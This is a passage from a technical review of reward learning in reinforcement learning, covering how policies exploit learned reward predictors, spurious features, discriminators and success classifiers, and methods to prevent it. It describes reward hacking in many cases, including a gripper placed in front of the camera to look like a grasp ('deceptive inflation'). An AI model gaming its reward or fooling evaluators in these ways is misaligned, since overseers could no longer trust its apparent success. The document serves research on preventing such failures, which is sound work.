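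The labels were exact and included failures as well as successes, so these results were not caused by careless annotation or a complete lack of bad examples. But all the labeled trajectories came from policies learning on the true reward. Such policies gain nothing by freezing mid-stride or hiding the blocks, so the labeled set probably contained few examples of either. Some unlabeled states look clearly unfamiliar, such as a view without any objects, but a motionless walking pose can closely resemble labeled images with high rewards.

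Xu and Denil first tried a remedy from earlier work on robots, training several predictors from different starting weights and using the lowest prediction. On the walker task, the policy initially did better than with a single predictor but soon deteriorated. Taking the minimum helps only if at least one predictor gives the bad behaviour a low score, and they concluded that none of the predictors was reliable there.

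### Withholding reward where the predictor is unreliable

Their own method keeps the predictor and adds a second network, *D*, which estimates whether the prediction for a state is reliable. The policy's reward becomes

$$\hat r_D(s)=\begin{cases}\hat r(s) & \text{if } D(s)>0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training *D* requires examples of both reliable and unreliable states. The labeled states serve as the reliable examples because the predictor's error on them is verifiably small. No states are marked as unreliable, but the replay buffer, which stores the policy's experience, contains a mixture of both.

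The simplest option is to treat the whole buffer as unreliable. This works while the policy is bad, but as the policy improves, more of the buffer resembles the good behaviour in the labeled set. *D* can then tell the buffer from the labeled set only by memorizing the labeled images, so it rejects nearly everything else, and the policy earns little reward even when it does the task well. In the stacking experiment, this version performed about as well as the final method at first, then stopped improving and got worse. On the lifting task, it predicted far too little reward, while the predictor without a filter predicted far too much.

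Xu and Denil instead treat the buffer as unlabeled and use positive-unlabeled learning, a way to train a classifier when only one class has labels. Let η, the class prior, be the share of the buffer on which the predictor is reliable. For any set of states *A*, let R¹(A) be the average loss of *D* if every state in *A* is reliable, and R⁰(A) the average loss if every state in *A* is unreliable. With *S* for the labeled states and *U* for the unreliable part of the buffer, the ideal objective is

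$$R=\eta R^1(S)+(1-\eta)R^0(U).$$

The second term is not directly computable, because nobody knows which states belong to *U*. But the buffer *B* is a mixture of reliable and unreliable states. If the reliable ones resemble the labeled set, then

$$R^0(B)=\eta R^0(S)+(1-\eta)R^0(U),$$

and rearranging gives the missing term as R⁰(B) − ηR⁰(S). With η = 0.5, R⁰(B) = 1.2 and R⁰(S) = 2.0, the term is 0.2, so the average loss on the unreliable states is 0.4, even though nobody has identified any of them.

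A neural network can break this estimate. If *D* becomes extremely confident that the labeled images are reliable, R⁰(S) grows without limit and the difference turns negative, although an average loss of this kind cannot be negative. The final version therefore adds a floor, which Kiryo and colleagues had introduced in 2017:

$$\tilde R=\eta R^1(S)+\max\!\left(-\beta,\;R^0(B)-\eta R^0(S)\right).$$

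When the difference falls below −β, the algorithm takes a step that raises it. The value of β was 0 for walking and lifting and 0.7 for stacking.

With this filter, lifting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, and stacking policies reached optimal performance. The filter also tolerated some harmless changes. In one test, lifting performance stayed near its best even though the distractor blocks had a different shape during policy training than in the labeled images.

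The method depends heavily on η. The researchers searched over values and chose 0.5 for walking and lifting and 0.7 for stacking. On the lifting task, 0.5 gave both the smallest prediction errors and the best policy. In a related experiment that used the same loss to train a success classifier, a low η led it to classify everything as a failure and a high η led it to classify everything as a success. The correct value should also rise during training, as more of the policy's behaviour resembles the labeled set, but the method keeps it fixed. Such a search is easy in a simulator that provides the true reward, and much harder on a task where the predictor is the only measure of success.

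The filter responds to unfamiliar states, whether or not the predicted reward is wrong. In the lifting example, it withheld the reward as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, before the arm dropped the banana. It would presumably do the same to a good strategy that moved the gripper out of view. The filter also depends on 0 being the lowest reward. Singh and colleagues use log-probability rewards, for which 0 is the maximum, so the filter would give the states it flags as unreliable the highest possible reward.

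Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, used the positive-unlabeled loss to train the reward predictor itself. Their predictor learned to distinguish a few hundred expert demonstrations from thousands of unlabeled recordings, and the policy then learned from the recorded data alone. The loss improved results on three of four tasks with a simulated arm. On one of these, a sliding task, the policy's average return was 214 with the loss, 173 without it and 312 with the true reward.

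### Labels that follow one policy

Even a predictor that is updated while the policy trains can lack labels in states that a new policy would visit. McKinney and colleagues showed this in a 20-by-20 grid, where a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inner room from an outer one and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The predictor learned from 2,500 simulated comparisons between 30-step clips while the original policy trained. The clips contain 150,000 steps in total for only 400 cells, but the original policy spent most of its time in the inner room. The outer room therefore had too few labels, and the predictor mistakenly gave some cells there high rewards.

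For the retraining test, the team computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen predictor directly instead of training one by trial and error, so a failure to learn cannot explain the results. Some of the new policies did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse. The worse policies had true returns near zero because a false reward in the outer room was larger than any reward available in the inner one.

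The predictor receives each cell as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that cell's position and 0 everywhere else. No cell lies farther along a line than another, so linear extrapolation has little effect here. If a cell never appears in the comparisons, training never changes the weights attached to it, and its predicted reward depends largely on their random starting values.

Averaging the rewards of five separately trained networks eliminated the failures in this environment, and every retrained policy did at least as well as its original. The networks' random errors partly cancelled out, which lowered the highest false rewards.

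The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward, with a penalty for large actions. The team collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds in every run and varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from about 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each training length, the researchers trained ten predictors, then trained five new policies on each predictor. With longer training, the original policies performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

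McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this is due to coverage. With 8 million steps, the labeled clips were concentrated on high-reward running, while with 1 million they were spread more evenly over good and bad behaviour. They suggest that the high-budget predictor overfits to good running and learns little about the transition from bad to good, which every new policy must go through. Their main evidence is a plot of the labeled clips from example runs at the two budgets, and they did not test the idea by, for instance, adding low-reward clips to the high-budget set. In a separate 10-by-10 grid world, a larger budget did not significantly harm retraining, although the learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps.

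The true reward in HalfCheetah is nearly linear in the predictor's inputs, which is the easiest case for extrapolation if the data extend in every direction. Retraining still failed, which is consistent with poor coverage but does not prove it. HalfCheetah is also less clear evidence of exploitation than the two-room grid, because the hypothesis is that the predictor gives weak guidance to policies early in training, not that it gives false high rewards. The researchers are similarly cautious about whether the retraining failures in Atari games have the same cause.

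### Recent reward models for robots

Robot reward models now train on much more data, but their developers still worry about states outside the training set. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a learned reward may give such states arbitrary or misleading values. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model on 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video, and they still consider it impossible for a training set to cover every state. Their model makes two estimates of progress through a task, one by comparing the current images with the start and one by comparing them with the goal. The two tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in unfamiliar ones. An optional check divides the difference between the estimates by their mean to get a relative gap Δ, and then computes a weight

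$$w=e^{-\alpha\Delta^2}.$$

With α = 1, estimates of 0.55 and 0.45 give a weight of 0.96, while estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.24. The system multiplies each update to its running progress estimate by this weight, so it mostly keeps the old value when the two estimates conflict sharply. The check cannot detect an error that affects both estimates equally, which can happen because the same network produces both.

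*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule close to Xu and Denil's. The system learns from 30 expert demonstrations per task and measures how far each new observation lies from the expert data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system sets the reward for progress within the current stage of the task to zero. A second detector resets the estimated stage to the first when the observation looks unfamiliar. The system matched or beat hand-written rewards on several difficult tasks, but no experiment removed the detectors alone, so their contribution is unknown.

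Like the pessimistic reward $\hat r-\lambda s$, these methods fail if the measured uncertainty is low where the predictor is wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives a reward less weight where several value estimates or annotators disagree. The annotators were synthetic, so we can learn little from the experiments about predictors trained on a few human labels. In the walker experiment, several separately trained predictors overrated the same bad behaviour, so methods based on disagreement may miss such errors.

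Another approach is to keep lowering the predictor's scores for the policy's own behaviour. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains its model to output 90% of its current progress estimate on the policy's trajectories, while continuing to train it on expert videos. This helped considerably on difficult simulated tasks such as opening a door and hammering. On an easier reaching task, the policy succeeded early and then its return declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the method had begun to penalize good behaviour, as happened when Xu and Denil treated the whole replay buffer as unreliable. *ProgAgent* (2026) pulls its predictions for the policy's states toward zero with high uncertainty, and may also penalize good behaviour.

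The best controlled recent experiment, in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), extended the labeled set instead. The researchers edited images from successful robot trajectories to show failures, such as an empty grasp, the wrong object or a gripper that does not let go, and labeled them with negative progress. They also made harmless edits, such as a new background or a partly hidden view, and kept the original labels. They then trained policies for three simulated tasks using frozen reward models. Average success was 72.2% without the edited images, 80.6% with them, and 86.8% when the reward model also received images from earlier in the attempt.

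The edits cover only the kinds of failure the team thought of. They helped much less on a real robot that had to fit a block onto pegs four times in a row. The edited images raised successful insertions from 46 to 50 out of 80, while the earlier images alone raised them to 67. The scene looks much the same after each insertion as before it, so the main difficulty was telling which point in the task a familiar view came from.

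## Spurious features that stand in for the reward

Even a large labeled set may not show which inputs determine the reward. A predictor may fit nearly all the labels by using a spurious feature, an input that accompanies reward in the labeled set without determining it. A policy can often change such a feature without doing the task.

### Two rewards that fit the same labels

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A robot should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red box.

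Let *s* be +1 for a large box and −1 for a small one, let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the predicted reward be $\hat r=as+bc$. The large red box then scores *a* + *b* and the small blue one −*a* − *b*, so under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of the annotator's choice is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a+b)}}.$$

The loss depends only on the sum *a* + *b*. A predictor that uses only size (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) and one that uses only colour (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) both give a probability of 0.98 for every labeled pair, so more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the robot later has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, the first predictor assigns a probability of 0.98 to the large box, and the second assigns the same probability to the small one.

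The weights the predictor learns depend on incidental details of training, such as how the inputs are scaled. If both weights start at zero and both inputs run from −1 to 1, gradient descent raises the weights equally, and the predictor gives the two new boxes the same score. If the colour input runs from −3 to 3 instead, its weight grows three times as fast. The input is also three times as large, so colour has nine times the influence of size, and the robot takes the small red box.

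A few exceptions in the labelled set may not reveal that the predictor relies on colour. If one comparison in 100 shows a large blue box against a small red one, the predictor is still right on the other 99. But a policy trained on it will pick the wrong box whenever both of those boxes are available.

Researchers call this causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues describe it with a causal graph in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Causal features determine the true reward, which determines the annotator's choice, apart from noise. Nuisance features don't affect the true reward, but they can correlate with causal features, either because both have a common cause or because of how the team collected the data. For example, a skilled policy may move an arm quickly and also bring it to the target, so speed correlates with reward in the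 recordings. A new policy can learn to move the arm quickly without the skill to reach the target.

The correlation may therefore hold only under the behaviour that produced the data. In a task from Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while holding a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a good sign of success. But if the reward predictor learns to reward still water, a policy can earn high predicted reward by stopping anywhere, without going near the goal.

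### Accurate predictors, failed tasks

Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of this problem in reward learning, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm should move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot should bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it should scratch a spot on a person's arm.

The conditions favoured the predictor. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which gave trajectories of very different quality. They compared all 52,326 pairs of 324 trajectories and labelled each pair by true return. The predictor's inputs included all the information needed to compute the true reward. The researchers then froze the predictor and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. The table gives averages over three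 runs, with a policy trained on the true reward for comparison.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's accuracy on test pairs | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Predicted return, policy trained on predictor | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted return, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, policy trained on predictor | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
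| True return, policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success rate, policy trained on predictor | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |

In every task except HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the predictor scored the bad policy above the good one, so the fault lay in the learned reward rather than the learning algorithm. In HalfCheetah, with the largest labeled set, the predictor gave the policy trained on the true reward a much higher score (816) than the policy trained on the predictor (191). The second policy did badly because it had failed to learn. Tien and colleagues attribute the better predictor to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the predictor's inputs.

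The Reacher policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torque applied at the joints, but the predictor also received the joints' angles and angular velocities. High velocity was weakly correlated with high reward in the labeled set, so the predictor learned a small positive weight on velocity. This weight made little difference in ordinary reaching, but spinning raised the velocity so far beyond anything in the labeled set that the predictor scored it above a successful reach. The predictor correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm was not spinning. Its 96.6% accuracy was a fair measure of how well it ranked trajectories like those in the labeled set.

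In Feeding, the policy moved the spoon to the mouth, past it and behind the person's head. The true reward decreases as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, but the predictor had learned to reward the signed difference in position along one axis. If *d* is the spoon's position in centimeters, with the mouth at 0 and the spoon approaching from −30, then rewards of −|*d*| and *d* are equal everywhere in front of the face. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the first is −20 and the second is +20. Most labeled trajectories approached from the front, so few labels could distinguish the two rewards. The researchers checked what the predictor had learned using saliency maps, which show how the predicted reward responds to a small change in each input. A correct predictor's response would change sign once the spoon passed the mouth, but this predictor's response stayed almost constant. The policy still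 succeeded in 60% of attempts, perhaps because the spoon reached the mouth on its way back.

The Itch Scratching policy held the tool near the itch and turned the last section of the robot's arm in a circle. The reward predictor had put too much weight on the commands to two of the arm's joints and had learned a signed difference instead of a distance.

A designer could remove joint velocity from the predictor's inputs because it is a nuisance feature, but the predictor needs the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is a causal feature. The predictor used this causal feature incorrectly, and deleting irrelevant inputs cannot fix that.

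### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the number of nuisance inputs and the size of the predictor. In Reacher, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of nuisance inputs left in. Removing all of them improved the policy drastically and raised test accuracy slightly, so the labels did contain some evidence against the spurious features. In Feeding, removing nuisance inputs did not help, as one would expect if the main error involved a causal input. Performance improved steadily with predictor size only in Feeding, which had the largest labeled set.

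Policies did much worse when the reward predictor was trained on imperfect labels instead of perfect ones, even though its test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated four kinds of annotator. One chose at random with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model, another gave less weight to the earlier part of a trajectory, another skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and the last gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. With the random annotator and the one that skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. In one comparison, a predictor with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5% that had trained on less data. Noise and nuisance inputs together were especially harmful.

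Random checker errors did little harm in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, but those errors were drawn afresh for each answer. A wrong training label changes the predictor's weights, so the same error recurs whenever the policy returns to a given state. Even a small share of wrong labels can therefore create an error that a policy can exploit. In a test where the annotator chose at random, only about 3% of the labels were wrong.

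Hiding a causal feature from the predictor reduced success even more. When the Feeding predictor could observe everything that affected the true reward, the policy succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. Without information about the food, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The predictor had put extra weight on the distance it could still observe, and on a joint angle and two action components that had nothing to do with the reward. The policy did not need to observe the food, since a policy trained on the true reward without that information succeeded 99.0% of the time. So a team that gives the predictor only the policy's inputs may be leaving out what the annotator is judging. The paper does not explain why the fully informed predictor did so much better in this comparison than in the main experiment, where success was 60.3%.

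Finally, some rewards depend on a combination of inputs that the predictor fails to learn. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The predictor received all the necessary measurements, including those from the previous time step, but it still failed with more labels, a larger network, perfect preferences and no nuisance inputs. Adding a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred drastically improved performance. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns to rely on a few inputs that correlate with reward throughout a trajectory and fails to learn a rule in which each input matters only in certain circumstances. This fix has limited practical use, because programming a scratch detector already solves much of the reward design problem.

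Because the bad policies had left the labeled states, the researchers tried penalizing policies for doing so. They trained a separate network to distinguish the labeled states and actions from those of a policy trained on the predictor, used its output to estimate the KL divergence, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. No multiple they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped, and performance got even worse. The penalty also came from a frozen network, and the policy apparently found errors in that network too. This is limited evidence against penalties in general, because the usual KL penalty for language models uses the actual probabilities of both policies, and the occupancy penalties in *Correlated Proxies* worked well.

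Labeling the policy's new behaviour did not solve the problem either. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew ten trajectories from the latest policy, labeled every new pair, and updated the predictor and the policy. After 50 rounds, the predictor's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Predictors updated during policy training have done better elsewhere, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, so this result shows only that fresh labels are not always enough.

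### Confusion in recorded data

In offline preference learning, the predictor trains on a fixed set of trajectories, so nobody can collect new ones to settle an ambiguity. Chen and colleagues built six small grid tasks to study this case. Three include the glass of water, and in the other three, position or colour is misleading. In one task, an agent should fetch a key. Most keys in the training data are yellow and most other objects are not, but at test time any object can have any colour.

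The recordings came from an almost random policy, a half-trained one and an expert. The researchers limited low-return recordings to 10% of the data, because real failures are expensive and rarely appear in logs. This probably also removed many recordings that could have exposed the false cue, such as those of an agent standing still in the wrong place. Each method received up to 300 comparisons from a simulated annotator on the simpler tasks and up to 600 on the harder ones.

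On a task with the glass of water and a strip of lava to cross, the standard method learned the real goal in some runs and the spurious one in others, even though all the runs used the same kind of data. The true return over five runs averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8.

Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, selects comparisons likely to resolve such ambiguities. It keeps a list of trajectories ranked from best to worst. At each step, it picks the trajectory whose place in the list would most reduce uncertainty about the predictor's weights, asks the annotator enough questions to find that place, and infers how the trajectory compares with the rest of the list. On the lava task, the average return rose to 17.7 and the standard deviation fell to 2.0. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times. The difference could be due to chance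 (p = 0.08), and on two of the six tasks IMPEC was not clearly better than the standard method. Choosing comparisons well can help only if the recordings contain an informative pair. If the agent stops only at the goal, for example, no comparison can distinguish still water from success.

### Discriminators that recognize the scenery

Adversarial imitation learning is even more exposed to spurious features, because its labels are not about quality at all. A discriminator network *D* learns to distinguish an expert's observations from the agent's own, and the agent receives the reward

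$$\hat r(s)=-\log(1-D(s)).$$

An observation earns a reward of 2.3 if the discriminator *D* assigns a 90% probability that it came from the expert, and 0.1 if *D* assigns 10%. The discriminator is updated as the policy trains, but learning any visible difference between the two sets of recordings will lower its loss, even if that difference is irrelevant to the task.

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain why the discriminator relies more on spurious features as the agent improves. At first, the expert succeeds and the agent does not, so the discriminator can distinguish them by success. Once the agent behaves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain, so the discriminator comes to depend on those and gives the agent little reward for good behaviour.

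The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with 100 human demonstrations per task. One task was to lift a red block, with a maximum return of 200. An agent trained with an ordinary discriminator reached about 165. After the researchers added a blue and a green block irrelevant to the task, the agent reached only about 30. The discriminator had memorized where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration. It classified those demonstrations almost perfectly, but when given 25 new ones from the same source, it classified them as the agent's.

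A further experiment confirmed the cause. The researchers started the agent's training episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the positions no longer showed whether an episode came from the agent or a demonstration. The agent then did much better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between distractors and failure, because the experiment removed the spurious cue but left the blocks in the scene.

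The proposed remedy, TRAIL, uses observations that contain almost no task behaviour, such as the first ten frames of each episode. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the agent's, it must be using features irrelevant to the task. Whenever its accuracy on these frames is at least 50%, training reverses the usual objective for them, which pushes the discriminator to unlearn the difference. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL reached a return of about 180. It also depended on random distortions of the training images, such as cropping and changes in brightness. Without them, its return fell to about 10.

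In *SeMAIL* (2023), a simulated cheetah must learn to run by imitating an expert recorded in front of different videos, so the background is an irrelevant difference between the two. With an existing imitation method, the discriminator gave the agent almost no positive signal. When the discriminator received only the part of the image showing the cheetah's body, its output stayed close to 0.5 and guided the agent toward the expert's behaviour.

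Only some of these failures are exploitation. An agent cannot choose where the blocks lie at the start of an episode, so it cannot collect the reward attached to their positions and just gets a poor training signal. But when the agent controls the spurious feature, its policy may converge to states that do not amount to meaningful behaviour, as *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) points out.

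### Supplying the missing information

If the labels fit two rewards equally well, something else has to decide between them. One source is variety among the demonstrators. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, assume that experts with different habits share the same underlying goal. Their method keeps each expert's data separate and minimizes

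$$\sum_e\left[L_e(\hat r)+\lambda\left(\left.\frac{\partial L_e(w\hat r)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where *L_e* is the loss on expert *e*'s data and *w* is a multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative is zero if making the rewards larger or smaller would not fit that expert any better. If the reward relies on a habit that only some experts have, their data favour a larger multiplier and the other experts' data a smaller one, so the penalty is positive.

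The researchers then ran a demanding version of the retraining test, in which the simulated robots had altered body masses. With one common algorithm, the average true return on a two-legged walker was −3 without a penalty and 4,163 with the invariance penalty. An ordinary smoothness penalty gave 3,388 on the walker, and on a one-legged hopper it did slightly better than the invariance penalty (3,383 against 3,335). The invariance penalty had a clearer advantage on a humanoid, with 5,108 against 1,789 for the smoothness penalty and 4,452 for no penalty. The best value of λ differed between robots, so the researchers chose it separately for each, which would be difficult without a known true reward.

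Annotators can also supply the missing information by giving a reason for their choice. ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, uses a language model to convert a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a vector. It then splits the internal representation of each trajectory into a part parallel to this vector and a part perpendicular to it. Training requires the parallel part to explain the preference. In the stricter version, the perpendicular part must contribute equally to the reward of both trajectories, so colour cannot account for the choice.

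They tested it on four simulated tasks in which a robot handles the larger of two cubes, and the cube's colour always matches its size during training. A standard predictor trained on images from one task ranked 83% of new pairs correctly for picking up the cube and 100% for pulling it. After the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 17% and 5%. Accuracy this far below 50% means that the predictor was mostly following colour. Training one predictor on all four tasks raised accuracy with swapped colours to 53% and 59%, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Adding reasons raised it to 96% and 98%.

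The gains were smaller when the predictor received numerical measurements instead of images, and on the pulling task the standard multi-task predictor was slightly better (91% against 86%). Policies trained on recorded data with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with standard ones. The method still worked fairly well when some reasons were missing. With numerical inputs and reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, its accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 78%, compared with 54% for the standard single-task predictor. The experiments all took place in simulation and used automatically generated reasons that were always correct, whereas human annotators may give vague or mistaken ones.

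*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify which inputs should affect the reward for a robot arm carrying a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks which of 19 state inputs are relevant. Training then adds random noise to each input marked irrelevant and penalizes any resulting change in the predicted reward. This worked better than deleting those inputs, because the language model sometimes marked a useful input as irrelevant. In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a predictor that received the instruction but was trained without the penalty.

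The team measured regret on a real robot arm by selecting the trajectory with the highest predicted reward from a test set and comparing its true reward with that of the best trajectory in the set. Regret was 44.8% lower than the baseline's with the language model's marks and 59.4% lower with correct marks. Selecting from a fixed set is a much weaker form of optimization than reinforcement learning, which can produce trajectories nobody has recorded, so these results provide little evidence about whether a policy in training would find the remaining errors.

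Other methods leave the predictor unchanged and alter its input. *GIFT* uses a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, such as packing art supplies, and then to match each new object with a training object that serves the same purpose. If the demonstrations showed a paintbrush, the predictor scores modelling clay as if it were the paintbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this gave more accurate rewards than matching objects by appearance or by name. For a robot that handles the wrong object, *CriticHack* scores each attempt again on altered images, with no new labels. Both methods depend on knowing which objects matter, and a mistake about that would make the reward wrong too.

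## Inputs that fool the predictor's perception

A predictor that scores camera images has to infer from the pixels whether the task is done, and it can get this wrong even if it has learned the right goal. An adversarial input is one that an optimizer has found by searching for inputs that produce a wrong output. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) gives an extreme case, a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% probability. A policy in training is also an optimizer, but it has much less control over the image.

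### Changing pixels and changing behaviour

The usual attack starts from a real image *x* and looks for the small change δ that raises the output most:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\hat r(x+\delta).$$

An attacker with access to the network can compute its gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the output. Suppose a success classifier computes a weighted sum of the 12,288 colour values in a 64-by-64 image, with weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and converts that sum to a probability. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker shifts each by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, the thousands of small changes add up to an increase of about 6.1. That raises a success probability of 0.05 to 0.96, although the image looks almost the same. Random shifts of the same size typically move the sum by only about 0.06 because they mostly cancel out.

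A policy has neither advantage. It chooses a few motor commands, and the physics and the camera turn these into an image *o(s)*. Its search is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat r(o(s_t))\Big],$$

so only images of states that the robot can bring about matter. The robot cannot lay a faint pattern over the scene, but it can turn an object, push it out of view or block the camera. A trick must also keep working despite small differences in lighting and position between attempts, which favours coarse tricks over delicate ones.

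Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from experience without predicting what its actions will do, also makes little use of the predictor's internals. A basic policy-gradient update follows

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,\hat G_t\Big],$$

where $\hat G_t$ is the predicted return from step *t* onward. The predictor contributes only its scores, and the formula contains no derivative of *r̂* with respect to the image. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Singh and colleagues use, does follow a gradient, but through a critic, a separate network that estimates future predicted reward. In either case the policy usually has to come across a fooling state before training can reinforce it.

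An agent can fool a network through its behaviour alone. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Adam Gleave discussed agents trained to defeat one particular opponent. This was often easy, and the winning agent could exploit a flaw in the opponent by behaving in a way that looked silly. A policy can likewise probe a frozen reward predictor throughout training.

### The gripper in front of the object

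Sometimes the policy first fools the person supplying the labels. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

The trick works because a camera image doesn't record depth. Up to scale, a camera maps a point at sideways position *x*, height *y* and distance *z* to the image position (*x/z*, *y/z*), so all points along one line of sight appear at the same pixel. A gripper hovering in front of an object can therefore look nearly the same as one closed around it.

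The predictor learns this error from its labels, as with the annotators' preference for hitting the ball over scoring in Pong. Testing it against more labels from the same judges would not reveal the error, and collecting labels during training did not prevent the trick. In Xu and Denil's stacking task, by contrast, the simulator provided exact labels, so when the arm hid the objects from the camera, the error came from the predictor rather than the labels.

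OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post gives no figures on how often the trick appeared, so it shows only that such a failure can happen. Lang, Foote and colleagues later studied evaluators who see only part of what happens. They call behaviour "deceptive inflation" when it makes the outcome look better to the evaluator than it is. Scott Emmons, a co-author, discussed the paper in episode 33 of AXRP (2024).

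### Success classifiers as rewards

Even when people judge success correctly, a classifier also needs examples of failure, and the choice of those examples largely determines what a policy can exploit. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of choosing them on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to move through a maze, and the classifier was given camera images and 1,000 examples of success. In the second, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away, and the classifier was given joint angles and coordinates, with 500 examples of success. In the third, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target, and the classifier was given camera images and 10,000 examples of success.

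The fixed classifier learned to distinguish these examples from an equal number of states visited by a random policy. A random policy seldom gets far, so its states probably include few near misses or unusual poses. The classifier can achieve a low loss with any feature that separates the goal from aimless movement, and its output on other kinds of states is extrapolation. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier can avoid exploitation only if its examples of failure cover the entire state space.

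The alternative, called VICE, keeps retraining the classifier with the current policy's own states as failures. With equal numbers of success examples and policy states, a sufficiently flexible classifier minimizes its loss at

$$D(s)=\frac{q(s)}{q(s)+\mu(s)},$$

where *q(s)* is the share of success examples that show state *s* and *μ(s)* is the share of its time that the policy spends there. If a failed pose makes up 10% of the policy's states and none of the success examples, retraining pushes its score toward 0. The policy then has to look for another false positive, which loses its reward in the same way.

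The same formula also lowers the score of a real success as the policy reaches it more often. A success that makes up 20% of the success examples and 5% of the policy's states scores 0.8. Its score falls to 0.5 when the policy spends 20% of its time there, and to 0.25 at 60%. VICE reduces this effect by building the known probability of the policy's action into the classifier, so an action doesn't lose reward just because the policy takes it often. Frequent visits to a state still lower the state's score. The classifier also cannot use negatives to separate a failure from a success if the two look identical to the camera.

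The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs. The last column gives the results for a policy that received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended almost as far from the goal as it had started. Fu and colleagues point to VICE's use of negative examples from the current policy to explain its better results, and they warn that an agent can learn to exploit a classifier. But they do not report how the fixed classifier scored the failed behaviour, so some of these policies may have failed to learn rather than exploited the classifier. VICE also outperformed training on the true success signal in two tasks, because its reward rises gradually and guides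 the policy before it first succeeds. This may also explain part of VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier.

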